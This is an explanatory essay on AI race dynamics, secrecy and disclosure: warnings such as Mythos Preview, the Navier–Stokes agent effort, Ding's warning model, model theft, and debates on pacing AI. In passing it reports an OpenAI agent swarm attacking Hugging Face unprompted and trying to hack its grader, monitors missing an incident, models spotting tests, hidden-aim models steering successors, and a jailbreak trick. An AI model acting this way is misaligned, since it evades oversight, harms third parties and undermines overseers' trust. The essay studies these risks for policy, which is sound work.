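The models also fix the number of competitors at the start, but a demonstration can persuade a government to begin a large-scale programme, as Hiroshima did in the Soviet Union. Publicity might calm two existing rivals while attracting a third. It might also deter countries that realise they could never catch up.

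None of the models includes a binding agreement, and most leave out trust. Secrecy can lower the risk in a single race but make it harder for rivals to negotiate before the next one. Enmity is a fixed number in the models, but in practice it depends partly on how governments treat each other. A rival that discovers a hidden programme may become more hostile than if the developer had announced it.

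Finally, in these models, public information about capabilities is accurate and everyone believes it. Khrushchev's public boasts about missiles were false. A developer that wants to calm a rival by being open needs some way to prove its claims, and the proof may reveal more than it wanted to share.

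## Does secrecy about AI hold rivals back, and what does it cost?

AI companies keep much of their work secret, partly so that competitors can't copy it. Secrecy probably works best for trained models and the details of how to build them. It works badly for the mere fact that a company has made progress, because rumours spread and a well-equipped rival can act on them the same day.

Secrecy also keeps regulators, outside researchers and the public from checking dangerous systems. This matters most when a company is already using a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

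### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

A company that discovers something dangerous about its own model has a reason to warn the people who could guard against it, but its competitors will hear the warning too.

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

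Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. One of the partners, Google, competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash hides the document's contents but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew in April. The company was much more open about the model's abilities and published test scores, including the highest of any model on several coding tasks. Rivals therefore learned how capable the model was, but not how to build it.

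The warning helped defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

It is harder to tell whether the warning also sped up a rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving vetted security workers access to its models, but that programme had been running since February. Ding points out that we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The expansion also gave more defenders access to an existing model, which is different from hurrying to build a stronger one.

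### The Navier–Stokes rumour

Better evidence that news of progress can set off a rival's work comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow under these equations can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. In response, it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents (copies of a model that can use tools and work on their own) solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes, and on 5 September a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI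 representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

The rumour that started the multimillion-dollar project was wrong. It seems to have started with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved the problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but not for Navier–Stokes itself. They had planned to spend longer on the write-up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they published early because word had leaked to OpenAI, and Buckmaster described one of the papers as "AI slop".

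The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI relied on the pair's work. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, an approach that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that Bubeck asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster said he would go public. But Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

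OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It gave different groups of agents every version of the official problem, including those with an outside force. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and its Euler result covers a fluid with no outside force. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work and apologises for the remark about Buckmaster's career. He says he wanted to recognise the pair's priority but thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof.

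OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports a more specific denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. The pair made their main breakthrough in mid-August, so if the denial is correct, their most valuable drafts came too late to influence the system.

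Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. That resemblance does not settle the question, because both groups drew heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Training records and the agents' logs would be better evidence. No independent investigator has tested either account.

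Altman has confirmed that the rumours prompted OpenAI's attempt, but it is less clear how much sooner the attempt happened because of them. OpenAI had started training the new model only on 28 August and was looking for hard problems to test it on, so it might have tried Navier–Stokes within weeks anyway. It also had the model and the computer chips ready, whereas a competitor that had to build a new model first could not have responded in a week.

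The mathematician Terence Tao fears that the episode will discourage people from sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour can now prompt a huge AI effort on an unfinished project. The software developer Simon Willison raises a similar concern about how much companies might spend to beat an unpublished solution. If they are right, competition will make researchers more secretive even about work that poses no danger.

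### When does a safety warning speed up a rival?

Anthropic's warning included test scores, so its competitors did not have to guess how advanced the model was. Ding asks what would happen if a warning proved only that a danger existed.

In Ding's model, a laboratory tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous capability. The laboratory knows whether its research is advanced, but its rival does not. Research counts as advanced if the laboratory has reached a milestone but the rival could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning about the danger also gives the rival some evidence of the laboratory's progress.

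The warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing software. For the rival, the confirmed danger is a reason not to rush, because an accident would hurt it too. The hint of progress is a reason to hurry, because there may be a valuable lead to overtake. The result depends on these quantities:

- q is the chance that a laboratory is advanced, given that it has found a danger.
- u is how likely the rival must think this is before it will accelerate.
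- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates, and K_L is what a less advanced one loses. K_H is larger, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.
- b is what a laboratory gains by giving a warning, including its own lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.

Each laboratory also has a cost of preparing the report, which varies at random.

If q is no higher than u, a warning never makes the rival accelerate. If q is higher, the rival accelerates some of the time. If it always accelerated, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet, most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and the rival would have no reason to hurry. If it never accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn as freely as the others, and the rival would gain by hurrying. In equilibrium, the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is exactly u.

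At that balance, the chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate is b divided by

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u),

up to a maximum of 1.

With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and b = 1, the divisor is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8, so a warning makes the rival accelerate 1/2.8, or about 36%, of the time. An advanced laboratory gives a warning only if preparing the report costs less than 1 − 2 × 0.36, or about 0.29. A less advanced laboratory will accept a cost of up to about 0.64, so it is more than twice as likely to warn of the same danger.

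If b doubles to 2, a warning makes the rival accelerate about 71% of the time. Laboratories also give twice as many warnings, so the rival accelerates four times as often overall. Advanced laboratories still give 40% of the warnings. An official who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

When b is only 1, a second outcome is possible, in which no laboratory ever gives a warning because each expects the rival to treat any warning as proof of progress. Ding argues that this silence is unstable because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by breaking it.

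Rewarding laboratories for warnings can therefore help or harm. Ding works through a separate example in which the chance of an accident is 3.6% if nobody gives warnings:

| Arrangement | Chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside reward | 11% | −0.020 |
| Reward of 1.7, the safest level | 38% | −0.039 |
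| Reward of 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| Reward of 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Reward of 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward. A laboratory that gains only by avoiding an accident will not warn if it expects the rival's response to cause more danger than the warning prevents. If the laboratory also earns publicity or a subsidy for warning, it may warn even when doing so raises the risk. It might also do so if the warning protected its own customers but the rival's haste endangered everyone else.

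A confidential channel lets a laboratory warn defenders about the danger without the rival knowing. In the example, combining the channel with a reward reduces risk more than six times as much as the same reward alone, even though a confidential report reaches fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories switch to the private channel. The rival then responds to public warnings much less often, which makes both kinds of laboratory more willing to report.

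This is a good argument for offering laboratories a private way to report, but the estimated size of the benefit is based on invented numbers and assumes that reports don't leak. Ding also assumes the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of progress would discourage the rival instead. Nobody has yet tested the model against real warnings.

Its most useful lesson may be that a government should not be reassured when the laboratories with the most advanced systems report no dangerous findings, because those laboratories have the strongest reason to hide them.

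### How well do AI secrets hold?

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from a model made by its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system and reached internal systems in less than 72 hours, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026). If three people at a small company could do this, a government's hackers could probably do more.

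A hacker can get into a company's internal systems without being able to copy its best model. In early 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions in the company's internal messaging system. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

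OpenAI told its staff and board about the theft that April, but not the public or the FBI. Digital Trends reports that the company saw no need to tell them, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, after more than a year in which the hacker knew more about OpenAI's designs than the officials who might have wanted to protect them.

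The most valuable thing to steal is the file of numbers, called weights, that makes up a trained model. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attack it. According to the study, a company would need years of work and help from its government to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Security may have improved since, but the Hacktron breach gives little reason to think the leading companies are close to that standard.

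A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This would have saved them some work, though it is hard to say how much. They still needed their own chips and engineers, and they would have to repeat the process with each new Claude model.

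Querying a public AI service can sometimes reveal part of a model's internal structure too. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* describes an attack that recovered one component of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, though one component is not enough to run a model.

Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, so a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview gives some protection from competitors as well as from criminals. Keeping a model entirely inside the company gives more. Protection from competitors gives companies a reason to hold back their best systems even when no safety concern requires it.

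Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think spies could quickly wipe out any country's lead in AI. If so, a company that relies on secrecy to stay ahead has less time than it thinks. But this is a stronger reason to improve security than to hide projects. A company can guard its model's weights while telling the public that the model exists, what it can do and what went wrong in testing. Hiding those facts does little to prevent theft, and it leaves honest outsiders uninformed.

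### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows how much can happen inside a company before the public hears of it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed that its internal model was "significantly more capable" than GPT‑6 Astra, which it had already released. By then, thousands of copies of the internal model had been working together for days.

OpenAI published a version of the proof that a computer can verify, so anyone could check the mathematics, but outsiders could not check the company's statement that it had kept the agents isolated and monitored. OpenAI's past monitoring gave some reason to want such a check. According to TNW, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company's monitors used to run only on systems in public use, not during internal tests, and no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

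In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examines the risks of companies using AI models internally. Companies have strong reasons to use their best models for AI research, because each improvement can help produce the next. A model with hidden aims might then influence the design of its successors, or get access to chips that nobody meant it to have. Much safety testing takes place just before public release, which may be too late to catch these problems.

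The company could also become far more powerful without attracting attention. A business normally has to hire people, sell products or raise money to grow, and outsiders can see this. A company whose AI systems did most of its research could advance very quickly with the same small staff. Apollo recommends that companies extend their safety rules to internal use, limit who can use the most capable systems and for what, and tell governments more about those systems.

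In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI, or AI that matches the best humans, to keep it secret while using it to automate research. Only a small group would know enough to judge whether the system was safe, and they would have spent years working to build it. Most of the world's AI safety experts would be unable to help. A few executives, perhaps with a few government officials, would also control an extremely powerful technology before anyone else could object.

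The Manhattan Project's scientists were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so a small, secret group can judge a risk correctly. But the risks of AI may be harder to judge, because the physicists had a calculation they could check, and nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate what a new model will do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives another reason for outside checks. It warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world, that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that developers have incentives to keep important information private. A regulator that sees only the test results a company chooses to share could therefore lack evidence that the company has, as well as evidence that nobody has.

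*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written to advise the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommends legal protection for outside researchers who test models and for employees who report dangers. Employees are particularly important when a company hides a model's existence, because nobody outside can report its dangers.

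### What is worth hiding

Complete openness would be reckless. If Anthropic had published every flaw that Mythos Preview found, criminals could have used them before anyone repaired the software. That reason for secrecy ended for each flaw once somebody fixed it. Instructions for making a biological weapon are more dangerous to publish, because people's vulnerability to the weapon can't be fixed the way a software flaw can.

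Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a broader argument for some secrecy. Bostrom thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, because it would spread useful technology. He worried about the period when somebody is close to building very advanced AI. If everyone has the same code and scientific knowledge, the leader will be only slightly ahead and may lose the race if it takes any safety measure that causes a delay. Secrecy could preserve a lead long enough for the leader to be careful.

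This is the best argument for keeping methods secret, and in the earlier race models, too, a larger lead can make caution less of a disadvantage. But the argument depends on the leader using the time for safety. A company might instead use its lead to build something even more powerful, and if the whole project is secret, nobody outside can tell which it is doing.

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. He was more worried about sharing code and scientific results, and less sure about revealing capabilities. The Navier–Stokes rumour gives some support to that last concern, because the belief that a rival had made a breakthrough was enough to start a large project.

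A company could therefore keep its training methods secret but still report that it is using a more capable model internally, what it uses the model for, and the results of its safety tests. Ding's model is a reason to send this information confidentially to people who can act on it, so that rivals get no new reason to hurry. Confidential reporting would help most with dangers that a few experts can fix, like software flaws. It would do less about the concentration of power that worries Kokotajlo, because only a few executives and officials would know.

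## Would slowing AI development hand the lead to a rival?

In 2026, the risk of losing the lead to a rival became the main political argument against slowing AI development. That September, the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down, and within two days President Trump replied that this would only please China.

The United States could probably slow down by a few weeks or a couple of months and keep its lead, but it might lose that lead if it slowed down by a year, unless China slowed down too. Many people who want a slowdown, however, think that anything much shorter than a year would do little for safety.

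### The dispute in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened that commitment by narrowing the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model. It applied the race objection to companies, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

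Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures for AI competition between America and China. In one, the American government has stopped Chinese companies from smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and copying American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government has done little and the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic urged policymakers to aim for the first future and did not suggest that American companies slow down.

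Many people who build these systems were more worried about speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

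On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

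Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument weakens the objection that slowing AI also slows safety research, if researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models.

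Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei put a limit on the second, because he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Otherwise, a Chinese government with the best AI could "militarily dominate democracies". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this limit.

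At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most concrete new idea was to require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop other models. Anthropic said it would experiment with a 14-day version. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

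### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the September proposal two days later, speaking to journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In a series of social media posts, he also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

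If the danger of AI is a hoax, Trump can oppose a slowdown without arguing that a rival would take the lead. A delay would have no safety benefit, so racing would be the better choice even against a rival that was barely trying. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is. They largely agree on China, since both think a Chinese lead would be a disaster.

The industry was divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed. The administration later took up some of Amodei's ideas. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that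 a White House accord with the industry recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

The Chinese reply was hostile for a different reason. Amodei's essay had also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

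Xiang is right that a government has little reason to believe a rival's proposal is about safety when that rival is trying to hold it back. Anthropic argues in its May paper that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, which in effect defends seeking a lead before negotiating. The Americans thought something similar in 1946, when they tried to negotiate over the atomic bomb while they alone had it, and the talks failed. But those talks had many other problems, so their failure does not show that bargaining from a lead never works.

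Some Chinese researchers feel trapped by the race too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that runs on chips at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He carries on because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's blog post is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but his reasoning is very close to Anthropic's in February.

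European governments also said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

### Why a lead might make AI safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping a lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly. He thought this period would be the most dangerous because systems would change faster than people could study them. A country a year or two ahead could slow down then and use part of its lead to work on safety, but one only a month or two ahead would feel unable to. On this view, anyone worried about accidents should want a large American lead.

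The argument fits the race models in which a leader takes more precautions when its rival is further behind. Anthropic similarly predicts that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release AI models before testing them properly, and governments will be reluctant to regulate.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about who would keep control of a very advanced system, and the swarm that alarmed Amodei in July 2026 came from an American company.

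Amodei's other argument would hold even if every AI system were safe. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance, make arrests and fight, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could do that work instead. A Chinese government that built it first might use it to make its rule permanent and to dominate other countries. This is a serious reason to care who is first. It is less relevant to whether a country could slow down by two months and keep its lead, because that depends on how far ahead the country is.

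A national lead is also hard for any one company to use to slow down. Suppose American companies are all nine months ahead of China but only a few weeks apart. If Anthropic slows down by two months, OpenAI or Google will overtake it long before any Chinese company catches up. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how strong this competitive pressure is. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most advanced projects, which would have avoided the problem. Amodei wants the companies to coordinate instead, but he says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

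Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be just long enough to cover Amodei's extra year or two. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the critical period will come before that lead is in place. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter critique of the May paper, questions whether the next two years will settle the competition and notes that Amodei had already published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025.

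### How long is the American lead?

Recent estimates of the American lead over China are vague. In April 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models were behind American ones by "several months or more". Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months". Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown they consider necessary.

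These estimates are based mainly on models that anyone can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be larger. But Chinese companies have started keeping their best models private, so outsiders may not see all of their progress either.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead should be measured in compute, the chips that train and run AI, rather than in months. Compute is the main American advantage, at about nine to one. As AI gets better at research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI to work in its economy and army. The United States could therefore lose a few months and make them up later. Planned spending also favors the United States. According to Chan, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba,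 one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If five American companies split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times the compute of a united Chinese project. American export controls might also break down during the slowdown. The compute advantage is a good reason to think a short delay is recoverable, but it depends on policies a future government could reverse.

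### How much of it would pacing use?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several proposals would delay AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two main milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a stricter measure, which would let companies use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable.

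The last column shows how these delays compare with the American lead, under the illustrative assumptions that the lead would otherwise stay at six months and that Chinese progress would not slow.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | What would remain of a six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days (to dangerous capabilities) | Not estimated | Nearly all of it |
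| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 5 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1–2.5 months |
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year (to the "intelligence explosion") | Not estimated | None, with China about 6 months ahead |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training an AI system. In the model, delaying it by six weeks slows AI development by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

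A waiting period slows AI development by making researchers use older AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately, using superintelligence as the milestone. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the short delays to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The effect grows later on, when faster progress leaves a 60-day-old model much further behind the newest one.

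The results depend on some strong assumptions:

- The 60–90 day waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. A real law would probably cover only large improvements, so it would cause less delay.
- AI takes over AI research soon and progress then accelerates sharply. The group's median forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027.
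- The amount of compute grows along a fixed path, at about 180% a year, and does not respond to how useful AI becomes.
- AI quickly acquires good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the last assumption matters. This version of the model separates the judgement needed to get good test results from the judgement needed to tell whether those results reflect something useful in the real world. If AI learns both equally fast, it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it learns the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That is a difference of 20 months, several times the delay from any of the waiting periods. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. In a slower world the waiting periods would probably delay AI even less, because old models would fall behind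 more slowly, but there would also be less need for them.

If these estimates are roughly right, the race objection is a poor argument against the 14-day wait. Even the 60–90 day wait would leave the United States ahead, though only narrowly. But Amodei said that a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, and as Gould and Bostock point out, his waiting period does not provide that much. The 15% cap would provide about a year, but that is longer than most estimates of the lead.

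### Would China slow down too?

The last column of the table is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. If any American delay also delayed China by half as long, the 60–90 day wait would reduce a six-month American lead to about 3.5 to 4 months, and the 15% cap would eliminate it.

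Nobody has measured how much an American slowdown would also slow China. Anthropic has reason to think the effect would be large, since it says Chinese companies have kept up only by copying American models and evading the chip controls. But Anthropic also wants to stop the copying. If it succeeded, the American lead would grow, and China would no longer slow down when the United States did. The government could still combine export controls with a waiting period, but it could not count on the full benefit of both.

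How companies slow down also matters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, slightly prefer a cap on AI R&D compute to a waiting period before deployment because the cap takes effect immediately, although the waiting period has more effect in the long run. They would use both. A cap also lets companies use their chips for other work. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Its research would slow, but it could earn more money in the meantime, and the chips would still be available if the government decided to speed up again.

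### Does racing defeat itself?

Everything so far assumes that the United States gains by staying ahead. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the beliefs motivating a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

People who favour racing usually think the winner could overpower every other country. If China's leaders agree, they will expect to lose their independence as soon as an American project succeeds, and they will have a strong reason to attack or sabotage it first. A system that could defeat a great power could also do terrible harm if its makers lost control of it. And the few people who commanded it might no longer have to answer to voters or courts, so a democratic country that won the race could cease to be democratic.

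If superintelligence would not give the winner that much power, both these dangers and the reason to race shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow winner could dominate the loser. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing. Racing may not even gain a country much time if spies can soon wipe out its lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes much of the present hostility to the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

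Bauschard notices a related inconsistency in Amodei's September essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes that it will obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. He could correctly reply that both outcomes are possible and bad, but the more likely it is that nobody can control the technology, the less it matters who builds it first.

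There is a real risk that China would attack if it believed it was losing the AI race, but a state in that position will not necessarily start a war. No American president attacked the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, although some generals wanted to. Leaders may wait because they are unsure how close a rival is, or because they fear a war more than the rival's weapon. They would also have no obvious moment to act against an AI project that improved a little every month.

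Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This is encouraging because trust can be built, but the conclusion holds only if both governments believe that racing is dangerous. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax sees nothing to gain from shared restraint, and better information about China would not change his view unless he first came to believe that AI is dangerous.

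### The case for a full pause

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The pause would gain time and show that the Americans were serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work and go as slowly as they could without losing.

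This plan responds to the race objection by trying to find out how determined China is. But if the talks failed after three months, the United States might have lost half of a six-month lead, although Chinese companies would have had fewer new American models to copy in the meantime. The hardest part would be deciding when the talks had failed, because China could gain by prolonging them, while American companies would be losing money and pressing the government to give up.

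Whether slowing down is worth losing part of the lead depends mainly on how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei thinks that careful work over a year or two could do a great deal. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead, so only an agreement could make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, it makes sense to give up part of the lead for a chance at an agreement. If Amodei is right, a modest slowdown backed by export controls might be enough, and a failed pause would waste months that safety researchers could have used later, when they had better models to study.

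Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but he criticizes Anthropic. Amodei says the company leads by example and that competitors copy its safety practices in a "Race to the Top", though he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, so the industry moves faster with precautions that will not be enough.

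### How far does the Manhattan Project comparison go?

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The comparison suggests that the United States faces a determined enemy, that a large enough effort will succeed, and that whoever finishes first will be safe. This picture partly fits AI in 2026.

China is a more real rival in AI than Germany was in the race for the atomic bomb. Germany had only a modest research project when the Allies feared it most, whereas Chinese companies have released models that anyone can compare with American ones. The Chinese government's aims are less clear, and it may want a strong AI industry without running a crash programme to build superintelligence. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, which is a serious commitment but much less than American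 companies are spending.

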